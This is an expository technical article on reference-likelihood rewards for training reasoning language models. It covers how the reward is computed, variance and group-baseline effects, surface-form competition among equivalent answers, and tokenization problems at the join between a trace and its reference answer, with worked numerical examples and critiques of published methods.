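# Surface-form and length bias in reference-likelihood rewards, and how it is corrected

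## How the probability of a reference answer becomes a reward

A reference-likelihood reward trains a language model to reason by using a reference answer, which is a correct answer supplied with the question. The model reads the question and writes out a chain of thought, and its reward increases with the probability it then gives to the reference answer. Several research groups proposed rewards of this kind in 2025, mainly for subjects in which no program can check an answer. Because the reference answer is one particular string of text, its probability depends on its wording, length, formatting and tokenization, as well as on whether the reasoning supports it. Researchers have devised several corrections for the part of the reward that reflects the string rather than the reasoning.

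These rewards grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a question many times, a checker marks each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where rules or test cases can check the answers. In law or chemistry, a correct answer can take too many forms for a rule to recognize. A second language model can act as the checker, but *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this requires a strong checker, takes up memory during training, and risks the trained model exploiting the checker's mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that need no known answer and are based instead on a model's own certainty or on agreement among its samples. A reference-likelihood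 reward needs a known answer for every training question, but no checker.

### The scoring pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before. To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The model can also score text it did not write, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. The product is the probability of the whole text.

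Write x for the question, z for the reasoning trace (the chain of thought), y for the model's own final answer and $y^*$ for the reference answer, the known answer from the training data. The model being trained is the policy, π. Scoring a trace takes three steps:

1. The policy samples a trace z and, usually, its own answer y.
2. The software cuts out y and puts $y^*$ in its place.
3. The policy processes x, z and $y^*$ together in one forward pass, and the software reads off the probability of each token of $y^*$.

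The third step takes little compute because every token is known in advance, so the model can process all positions at once instead of writing them one by one. Zhou and colleagues, in their VeriFree method, sampled eight responses to each of 16 questions per training step and scored each response this way. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that the reward does not depend on y, so the model can stop writing when the reasoning ends.

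There is encouraging but limited evidence that this probability measures how good the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model and found a correlation of 0.82, over the course of training, between the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. However, both quantities tend to rise during training, and a correlation across training steps does not establish that the score can tell a good trace from a bad one on the same question, which is what the training algorithm needs.

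### Four ways to combine the token probabilities

The scoring pass yields one probability per token of the reference answer, and the algorithm needs a single number. Let n be the number of tokens in $y^*$, and let

$$p_t = \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

be the probability of the t-th token given the question, the trace and the earlier tokens of the answer. Four rewards are in common use. As an illustration, suppose that the reference answer is 8/5, split into the three tokens "8", "/" and "5". After trace A the model gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. After trace B, which has gone wrong, it gives them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9.

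| Reward | Formula | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$ | 0.684 | 0.144 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$ | −0.38 | −1.94 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$ | −0.13 | −0.65 |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$ | 0.88 | 0.63 |

VeriFree uses the sequence probability as the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue for the log-probability, which *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses, and test the average log-probability as a variant. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced the mean token probability in *RLPR*. They preferred it to the product of the token probabilities because a single unlikely token, such as a synonym, changes the mean less.

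For traces of one question, the first three rewards always produce the same ranking, since the logarithm and division by n both preserve order. The gaps between rewards differ, however. A fall in sequence probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the sequence-probability reward by less than 0.01 but the log-probability reward by 4.6. Training on log-probability therefore strongly penalizes a near-zero probability for the right answer, while training on sequence probability barely penalizes it. The mean token probability can change the ranking. If one trace gives the three answer tokens probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 1, and another gives each token 0.5, the first has the higher mean (0.7 versus 0.5) but the lower product (0.1 versus 0.125).

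### Sequence probability as an expected exact-match reward

Of the four, the sequence probability has the clearest justification. Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct, and that a checker gives 1 when the model's answer y is identical to $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues start from the expected reward under this checker and carry out the average over y exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

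The indicator is zero for every answer except $y^*$, so the sum reduces to one term, the sequence probability of $y^*$. In the example, if the model sampled many answers after trace A, 68.4% of them would be exactly 8/5, and the checker's average reward would be 0.684. The scoring pass computes the same number without sampling any answers. This assumes that only one string is correct. If 1.6 is also acceptable, the sequence probability of 8/5 leaves out the probability the model assigns to 1.6.

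The two methods agree on average, but they differ in noise. Training never sees the true expected reward, only an estimate from a few samples, and a noisier estimate means slower or less stable learning. VeriFree's variance theorem states that its gradient estimate, the estimated direction in which to change the model's parameters, varies no more than the checker's. The proof splits the variance of the checker-based estimate $\hat G_{\text{check}}$ by its two sources of randomness, the trace and the answer:

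$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{check}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \mid z}(\hat G_{\text{check}})\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\hat G_{\text{VeriFree}}).$$

The first term on the right is the variance from sampling different answers after the same trace. It cannot be negative, and VeriFree eliminates it. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its average where that average can be computed. After trace A, the checker's reward is 1 with probability 0.684 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.684 × 0.316, or about 0.22. VeriFree's reward after the same trace is always 0.684. The reduction in variance is largest when the probability is 0.5 and shrinks as it approaches 0 or 1. Both methods still have the variance from sampling different traces.

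Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree reached higher MMLU-Pro accuracy in fewer steps than training with a model-based checker, and they attribute this to the lower variance. The 8-billion-parameter model ended at 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checker, but the 1.7-billion-parameter results were almost level, at 46.9% and 47.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of lower variance, because the checker could also accept equivalent answers and its reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers whose length differed from the reference.

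### The two parts of the gradient

An ordinary checker is fixed while the model learns. A reference-likelihood reward comes from the model itself, so a change to the parameters θ changes the traces and also changes the score that each trace receives. The expected reward is a sum over traces of $\pi(z \mid x)$ times $R(z)$, both factors depend on θ, and the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla R(z)\,\big].$$

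The first is the reasoning term. It makes a trace more likely in proportion to its reward. The second is the reference-answer term, which leaves the trace alone and makes the model more likely to write $y^*$ after it. For the sequence probability,

$$\nabla R(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z),$$

which is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by how probable that answer already was. For the log-probability the weight is 1, whatever the trace, and for the average log-probability it is 1/n.

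The weight sets how much a flawed reasoning trace affects training. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when there are 6. With a weight of 1, training pushes the model to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7, and they suspect that this teaches it to disconnect its answers from its reasoning. With the sequence probability as the weight, the flawed trace contributes little. Their ablations, which removed or changed one component at a time, did not test this hypothesis.

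Yu and colleagues leave this term out. Their derivation treats the reward as a fixed number, and their update applies it to the whole sampled response, including the model's own answer $y$. Training therefore only makes the model more likely to produce those of its own responses that scored well, without directly training it to write $y^*$.

The reference-answer term trains the model on the exact string in the dataset, so some of the rise in reward during training can come from learning how the dataset's answers are worded rather than from better reasoning.

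### Rewards relative to other traces

Sequence probabilities are never negative, so the raw reasoning term pushes up even bad traces, only less than good ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the trace. This is because the probabilities of all traces sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so $\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$ averages to zero, and so does its product with the baseline.

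A good baseline is the typical reward for the same question. The algorithm samples a group of G traces and replaces each reward by a group-relative advantage, which measures how the trace did compared with the rest of its group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a version called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models, crediting the estimator to work from 2019. It subtracts the mean reward of the other traces:

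$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Leaving out the trace's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that trace, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. When Zhou and colleagues removed this step from VeriFree, the final accuracy of their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell by more than 3%.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

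$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

The choice of mean makes little difference. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the full group mean gives exactly (G−1)/G times the RLOO advantage, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The two algorithms differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation. For example, four traces of one question with rewards 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

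| Change | Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | −0.47, −0.07, 0.07, 0.47 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| Add 0.1 to each | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.47, −0.07, 0.07, 0.47 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| Halve each | 0.05, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 | −0.23, −0.03, 0.03, 0.23 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |

Adding a constant to every reward raises the mean by the same amount, so the constant cancels in both GRPO and RLOO. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant scales the differences and the standard deviation equally, so the constant cancels in GRPO, but in RLOO it scales the advantages. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves the GRPO result for any reward of the form aR + b with a > 0. The cancellation also removes intentional scaling. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), giving each question its own multiplier had no effect on right-or-wrong rewards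 under GRPO until the division by the standard deviation was dropped.

Implementations usually add a small constant to GRPO's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *ReMaRL* (2026). With this constant, the advantages are only approximately invariant to the scale of the rewards. If the constant is 0.0001 and all four rewards shrink by a factor of 10,000, the largest advantage falls from 1.4 to 0.28. Long answers can easily have sequence probabilities that small.

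Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies tiny differences in reward. Rewards of 0.9000, 0.9030, 0.9040 and 0.9070 receive the same GRPO advantages as the four in the table, although the traces hardly differ, so whatever caused the small differences affects the update at full strength. Yu and colleagues guard against this by discarding questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation compared with a running average.

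### Shared and trace-dependent bias

Some distortions of the reward are shared biases, meaning that they affect every trace of a question in the same way. For example, a reference answer with an unusual spelling may be a hundred times less probable than one with a plain spelling, whatever reasoning precedes it. This lowers the log-probability reward of every trace by log 100, about 4.6, and both GRPO and RLOO cancel the shift. If the reward is the sequence probability, every trace's reward is divided by 100 instead. GRPO cancels this change of scale, apart from the small constant in the denominator, but RLOO's advantages for that question become a hundred times smaller, so the question has almost no effect on training. At worst, a shared bias changes how much a question counts in the reasoning term, without changing the ranking of its traces.

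The cancellation does not extend to the reference-answer term. VeriFree applies the RLOO baseline only to the reasoning term and weights the reference-answer term by the raw sequence probability. An oddly spelled reference answer therefore gets a hundredth of the weight there as well, and the model is slow to learn to write it. Algorithms that do not compare traces within a question lack this cancellation even for the reasoning term. Yu and colleagues propose subtracting the score that $y^*$ gets with no reasoning, to remove the influence of the question and the reference answer. But that score is the same for every trace of a question, so plain subtraction adds a constant shift, which comparing traces within the question cancels anyway.

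A trace-dependent bias is one that differs between traces of the same question. For example, one trace may state its result in the same notation as the reference answer, while another, equally sound, ends with 1.6 where the reference is 8/5. If matching notation adds 0.5 to the reward of the worst of the four traces above, the rewards become 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and that trace's RLOO advantage rises from −0.47 to 0.03. The third trace's advantage falls from 0.07 to −0.10, so training now pushes the model away from it, although the trace itself has not changed. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change these signs. A baseline shared by the whole group cannot correct the bias either, because the bias changes the differences between rewards that the algorithm learns from.

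Pooling traces from different questions can hide a length bias. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and measured how trace length correlates with the log-probability of the reference answer. For a Llama model on a set of mathematical proofs, the correlation was near zero and slightly positive across all traces, but clearly negative when computed within each question and then averaged. Longer traces thus tended to score worse than shorter ones for the same question, consistent with training, where traces rapidly became shorter.

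## How wording divides probability among equivalent answers

A language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the strings it could write next. Strings that mean the same thing therefore take probability from one another, and a correct answer can score low because the model usually words it differently. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect "surface form competition".

The main example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub", which is not on the list, is a far more common term. The probability the model gives to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", which may then score below a wrong option such as "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the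 correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

Small changes in wording can greatly change an answer's probability. After "The bar closed because", the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" was about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. When Holtzman and colleagues instead had the model score one fixed sentence about the bar closing after each explanation, that sentence's log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

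A reference-likelihood reward resembles the reversed question. The scored string $y^*$ is the same for every trace, and only the text before it changes. If an odd wording costs the same factor after every trace, the bias is shared, and comparing traces within the question mostly cancels it. Problems arise when traces differ in how they divide probability among the wordings. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the equivalence class of $y^*$, meaning all strings that count as the same correct answer. Then

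$$\pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \pi(\mathcal{G} \mid x, z) \times \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x, z)}{\pi(\mathcal{G} \mid x, z)}.$$

The first factor is the probability of a correct answer in any wording, which is what the reward should measure. The fraction is the share of that probability that goes to the reference's wording. If this share varies from trace to trace, so does the bias, and it does not cancel when traces are compared.

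Wording still affects likelihood scores in recent models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both saw the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the English 1-billion-parameter model scored 5.3 points higher than the Spanish one when answers were chosen by likelihood, but both scored about 33% when they wrote out their answers. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points at this size. This overstates the effect of wording, because the correct option gets several wordings and each wrong option gets only one. The paper's method, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the best one, which reduced the gaps between the matched English and Spanish models to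 less than 1 point.

### When competition can change a choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned the idea into a measurable quantity. For a question x with a set of options $\mathcal{L}$, let $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ be the equivalence class of option $\ell$. The amount of surface form competition is the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the options:

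$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal{L}, x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big).$$

Computing SFC exactly would require a complete list of synonyms, which is rarely available. An upper bound can be computed from just the total probability of the answer choices, $\mathrm{PMA} = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x)$. The total probability of the synonyms is at most the remainder, so SFC lies between 0 and 1 − PMA.

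The bound gives a condition under which competition cannot change the model's choice. If $\hat y$ is the most probable option and $y_2$ the runner-up, the choice is safe when

$$1 - \mathrm{PMA} < P(\hat y \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x).$$

For example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45.

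Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested whether reducing competition improves accuracy. Using six models and three datasets, they listed the options in the prompt and added solved examples. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models. But reducing competition did not reliably raise accuracy, so a model can evidently learn which strings are allowed without getting better at choosing the right one. For OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two models trained only to predict text, listing the options made them much more probable but substantially lowered accuracy.

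The safety condition does not apply to reasoning traces. The options of a multiple-choice question share one probability distribution, so the leftover probability limits every option at once, but each trace has its own distribution. Suppose $y^*$ has probability 0.6 after one trace and 0.2 after another. Equivalent wordings could hold the remaining 0.8 after the second trace, which could make the second trace better. Unless the leading trace gives $y^*$ a probability of 1, we cannot rule this out from the scores alone.

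### A sound trace that scores below a muddled one

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5. Trace A reasons correctly but works in decimals, so the model will probably write 1.6. Trace B is muddled and usually leads to a wrong answer, but it works in fractions.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 8/5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of 1.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Probability of wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.70 |
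| Reward for 8/5 alone | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RLOO advantage | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward summed over 8/5 and 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| RLOO advantage with the sum | 0.65 | −0.65 |

If the reward is the sequence probability of 8/5 alone, training makes the muddled trace more likely and the sound one less likely. Using the summed probability of both correct forms as the reward reverses this.

Subtracting the same constant from both rewards, such as the score of $y^*$ without reasoning, cannot correct the ranking, because (0.10 − c) − (0.30 − c) is −0.20 for every c. The same holds for log-probabilities. A correct adjustment would have to add 0.85 to trace A and nothing to trace B, which requires knowing the probability each trace gives to 1.6.

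Yu and colleagues chose the mean token probability partly to make the reward less sensitive to synonyms. In this example, it reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.10 to the first token of 8/5 and nearly 1 to each of the other two once it has written "8". Trace A then scores (0.10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.70 and trace B scores 0.77, so B still wrongly ranks above A. If these two traces form the whole group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also restores the gap to full size, giving A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of 1.

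### Crediting every equivalent answer

The direct remedy is to reward the probability of the whole equivalence class. If a checker accepts every string in $\mathcal{G}$, the derivation that gave the sequence probability as an expected exact-match reward now gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \in \mathcal{G}\}\big] = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{G}} \pi(y \mid x, z).$$

This reward still averages over the model's answers exactly, so it keeps VeriFree's reduction in variance. Each extra wording requires another scoring pass, though the software can batch these passes.

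The strings whose probabilities are summed must be mutually exclusive, or the sum can exceed 1. Since 1.6 is also the beginning of 1.60, each scored string should include the marker that ends the answer. With a log-probability reward, the probabilities should be summed before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log-probabilities of the separate wordings would penalize a trace that strongly favors one of them, because the others would then be very unlikely.

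ParaEval takes the maximum over wordings instead of the sum because Janeiro and colleagues want to measure whether a model has learned a fact in any form. The sum is better for training. If each of five correct wordings has a probability of 0.19 after a given trace, the model answers correctly 95% of the time, but the maximum is only 0.19.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding equivalent reference answers improves VeriFree. To collect these answers, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-12k, a set of competition mathematics problems, with rewards from a rule-based checker. They then sampled the model's answers to each question and kept those that Math-Verify accepted as correct. They used VeriFree to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on the original and extended datasets, and compared them on four mathematics benchmarks. The models trained with the added answers did slightly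 better, and Zhou and colleagues call the reliance on a single reference a minor limitation.

That conclusion may not extend far beyond mathematics. Competition answers are short and follow strong conventions, so the reference often has most of the probability already. The added answers also came from one model, which may have produced few of the less common forms. A sentence in law or biology has many more paraphrases. The main VeriFree experiments mostly avoided such answers, since Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions with answers under seven tokens.

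Building the equivalence class is the harder problem. If a checker decides which answers belong, it can omit correct forms and admit wrong ones, and these mistakes carry over into the reward. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used mathematics checkers on rewrites that preserve an answer's meaning by construction. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. One also accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, because it allowed an error proportional to the size of the number. Outside mathematics, there may be no rules for deciding equivalence. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that grouping outputs by meaning can handle simple cases of competition between equivalent wordings but is hard to generalize.

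### Rewards for answers that depart from the reference

Some methods avoid listing equivalents and use the model's own answer y as well as the reference. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus for answers that differ moderately from the reference. Let $r(y)$ be the mean token probability of an answer after the trace. The method computes

$$\Delta r = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\big)$$

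and gives the trace the reward

$$\alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\, \Delta r \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta r \le r(y^*)/\gamma\big], \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

The bonus is based on the idea that if the model assigns its own answer almost as much probability as the reference, the two are probably consistent. The limit $r(y^*)/\gamma$ grows with the model's confidence in the reference, so the method allows more variety once the model can produce the reference answer.

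The formula does not fix the problem in the example above. After trace A, the model gives its own answer, 1.6, more probability than 8/5. The difference is negative, so $\Delta r$ is 0 and the trace receives no bonus. The bonus goes only to answers that are slightly less probable than the reference, and the formula does not check whether they are correct. With the default settings, β = 0.01 and γ = 10, the bonus is at most a thousandth of $r(y^*)$, so it can matter only when the traces of a question otherwise have nearly equal rewards.

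Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that DARL outperformed RLPR, whose reward is $r(y^*)$ alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions with each method. DARL averaged 51.3 against RLPR's 50.0 on six reasoning benchmarks, and 46.5 against 37.0 on seven benchmarks of logic, coding and writing.

Their ablation suggests that the bonus accounts for only part of the second gain. Setting β to 0 removes the bonus and leaves RLPR's reward, so this run should perform like RLPR. The ablation covers three benchmarks. The run without the bonus scored much higher than the RLPR model of the main comparison on AutoLogic and HumanEval+, and the same on WritingBench:

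| Benchmark | RLPR in the main comparison | DARL with β = 0 | DARL with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogic (English) | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| WritingBench | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

On average, DARL scores 9.8 points higher than RLPR on these benchmarks, but only 3.5 points higher than DARL without the bonus. The averages change irregularly as β increases: 59.2 at β = 0, 62.6 at 0.01, 60.2 at 0.05 and 61.3 at 0.10. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised the average on the seven general benchmarks from 43.6 to 44.8. The bonus may well help, but its effect is probably closer to a few points than to nine.

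Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's answer in another way. They sample several traces $z_1, \ldots, z_M$ for a question and reward an answer y by

$$\rho(y, y^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(y \mid x, z_j)\, \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi(y \mid x, z_j)}.$$

An answer's score is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the traces that make the scored answer likely. An answer scores well if the traces that lead to it also tend to lead to the reference. For a question whose answer is 14, the method gave 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and almost nothing to 94. Xiao and colleagues present the 0.313 as credit for being close, although 13 is a wrong count.

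An equivalent answer benefits only if the same traces make both wordings likely. In the 8/5 example they do not. With traces A and B as the sample, the answer 1.6 receives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.10 + 0 \times 0.30}{0.85 + 0} = 0.10,$$

while 8/5 receives 0.25. If all the wrong answers are the same string, that string receives 0.29, more than either correct form. The average reward over all answers is also unchanged from exact matching, as Xiao and colleagues prove, so the method redistributes credit among answers without adding any for the equivalence class as a whole. In their experiments it still beat exact matching, VeriFree, a rule-based checker and a model-based checker on average after training on non-mathematical questions, for both 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Real traces may mix notations more than A and B do, and partial credit may help for reasons unrelated to wording.

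### Evidence that paraphrases receive too little credit

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in training rewards. Citing the DARL study, Gupta and Joshi state that probability rewards "under-credit correct paraphrases". They also argue that VeriFree replaces the wrong acceptances of a model-based checker with the wrong rejections of exact matching.

Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each reference answer three ways without changing its meaning. They removed duplicates and checked a random sample of 2,000 rewrites by hand, and all were valid. During training with DARL and with RLPR, they generated eight responses per question, replaced the answer in each with the original reference or a rewrite, and recorded the average log-probability. As training progressed, the DARL model gave both the references and the rewrites higher probability than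 the RLPR model did.

This experiment is indirect evidence for the review's claim. It compares how two trained models score the same paraphrases. It does not measure how much reward a sound trace loses when it leads to a paraphrase, or compare correct paraphrases with wrong answers. Under the formula, a paraphrase can lower the reward, as in the 8/5 example, but the experiment does not establish how often this changes the ranking of real traces.

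Other evidence suggests that the reward works reasonably well on average. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR's reward reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, meaning that a randomly chosen correct response outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. A rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69. The mean token probability can therefore undervalue some paraphrases and still separate right answers from wrong ones better than these checkers.

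### Learning the reference's phrasing

The reference wording's share of probability also changes during training, because the reference-answer term of the gradient treats every string other than $y^*$ as a mistake.

Trace A shows the effect. For simplicity, treat 8/5, 1.6 and the wrong answers as three outcomes, each with an adjustable score $u_k$ from which the model computes its probability $\pi_k$ through a softmax. The gradient of the reference's log-probability is then

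$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_{8/5}}{\partial u_k} = \mathbf{1}\{k = 8/5\} - \pi_k.$$

This equals 0.90 for 8/5, −0.85 for 1.6 and −0.05 for the wrong answers. About 94% of the downward push falls on 1.6, which is also correct. VeriFree multiplies all three numbers by the sequence probability, 0.10, so the push is weak at first and strengthens as 8/5 becomes more likely. With the log-probability as the reward, the multiplier is 1 from the start.

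If this continues until all the probability of 1.6 has moved to 8/5, the reward for trace A rises from 0.10 to 0.95. The trace is unchanged and the probability of a correct answer stays at 0.95, so the whole rise comes from learning the dataset's notation.

The same process can reduce the original bias. If a dataset always writes fractions, the model learns to convert decimals, the reference's share of the probability among equivalent answers approaches 1 after every trace, and the reward again ranks traces by their chance of being correct. This is another possible reason why adding equivalent answers helped VeriFree so little. If the dataset mixes notations unpredictably, the model cannot learn which one to use, and equivalent answers still split the probability.

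In that case, the reward determines what the model learns. Suppose that 60% of references are fractions, 40% are decimals, and the question doesn't indicate which to expect. Under the sequence probability, always writing fractions gives an average reward of 0.60, while matching the 60–40 split gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the best policy never writes decimals. Under the log-probability, matching the split is best, because assigning near-zero probability to 40% of the references would be heavily penalized. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Their models trained on sequence probability often gave reference answers very low probability, and they suggest that log-probability training spreads probability over all plausible answers. They explain this by how each reward treats wrong answers, but competition between wordings would tend to produce the same contrast.

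RLPR has no reference-answer term, so it does not train the model directly on the reference's wording. It can still teach that wording indirectly, because traces that end in the reference's notation score higher. Two case studies in the DARL paper are consistent with this. On a chemistry question whose reference answer was 0.00837 M, the RLPR model answered in that form, while the DARL model wrote 8.37 × 10⁻³ M. On a physics question whose reference answer was 154.55 nm, the RLPR model answered 155 nm and the DARL model 1.55e-7 m. All four answers are correct to within rounding, but two examples are too few to show a general tendency.

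Tests that do not depend on the reference's wording are a better measure of whether reasoning has improved. Zhou and colleagues evaluated VeriFree on multiple-choice questions and on mathematics problems graded by Math-Verify, which accepts equivalent forms. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% after training. Learning how a dataset words its free-form answers could hardly produce that gain, although learning to finish with an answer in the required format may account for part of it.

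## Tokenization and formatting at the start of the answer and inside it

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to text, so two identical copies of an answer can receive different scores if their tokens differ. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally splits a given text in one standard way. But where it splits depends on neighboring characters, and a reference-likelihood reward joins a trace sampled from the model to an answer from the dataset.

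### The join between the trace and the reference

VeriFree prompts the model to put its final answer inside `<answer> \boxed{} </answer>`. It then cuts the response, keeps everything before the cut as the trace, and replaces everything after it. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting right after `<answer>` can go wrong, because the tokenizer may treat ">" differently depending on what follows it.

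Suppose the vocabulary has a token for ">(" as well as separate tokens for ">" and "(", and the reference answer is the point (3, 4), written directly after the `<answer>` tag. In ordinary text, the tokenizer merges the two characters, so after `<answer` the model might give ">(" a probability of 0.9. If the software cuts the text after ">" and tokenizes the two pieces separately, the model has to predict "(" after a lone ">". That token sequence is very rare in the training data, so the model might give "(" a probability of only 0.01. The reward falls by a factor of 90, although the text is exactly what the model would have written.

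Joining the text first and tokenizing it afterwards avoids this error but can cause another. Suppose the model's own answer began with "(" and the reference is 8/5. The model sampled the token ">(", but the joined text has ">" as a separate token. Policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of tokens on the assumption that the model sampled them. Here it would adjust the probability of ">", which the model did not sample, so the data would be off-policy.

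The low probability of "(" after a lone ">" lowers the reward of every trace for a question by a similar factor, so it is close to a shared bias. The mismatch between sampled and trained tokens varies within a question, because it affects only traces whose own answers began with a merging character.

Zhou and colleagues end the trace at `<answer`, without the closing bracket. Standard vocabularies have no token containing "r>", so no token can span the cut. The trace keeps the same tokens whatever answer follows, and the tokenizer can merge ">" with the first character of the reference as usual. In the example, the inserted text now begins with ">(", which has a probability of 0.9. The software can also stop generation as soon as the model writes `<answer`. Zhou and colleagues decided against marking the boundary with new special tokens because the base model never saw such tokens in pretraining,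 and adding them could harm its performance.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without the fix and tracked accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Without it, with the cut after the full `<answer>` tag, training was unstable and converged less well, which they attribute to off-policy data. They plot the result but give no figure for the difference. The experiment covers one small model and one tag, so it shows that the join can matter, but not how much it matters elsewhere. It also does not separate the effect of wrongly scored references from the effect of updates to tokens the model never sampled.

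The fix depends on the tag, so a format that introduces answers with other characters needs its own vocabulary check. The fix also doesn't address the end of the answer. If the tokenizer merges the last character of (3, 4) with the closing brace of `\boxed{}`, one token contains part of both the answer and the wrapper, and the software must count either all of it or none.

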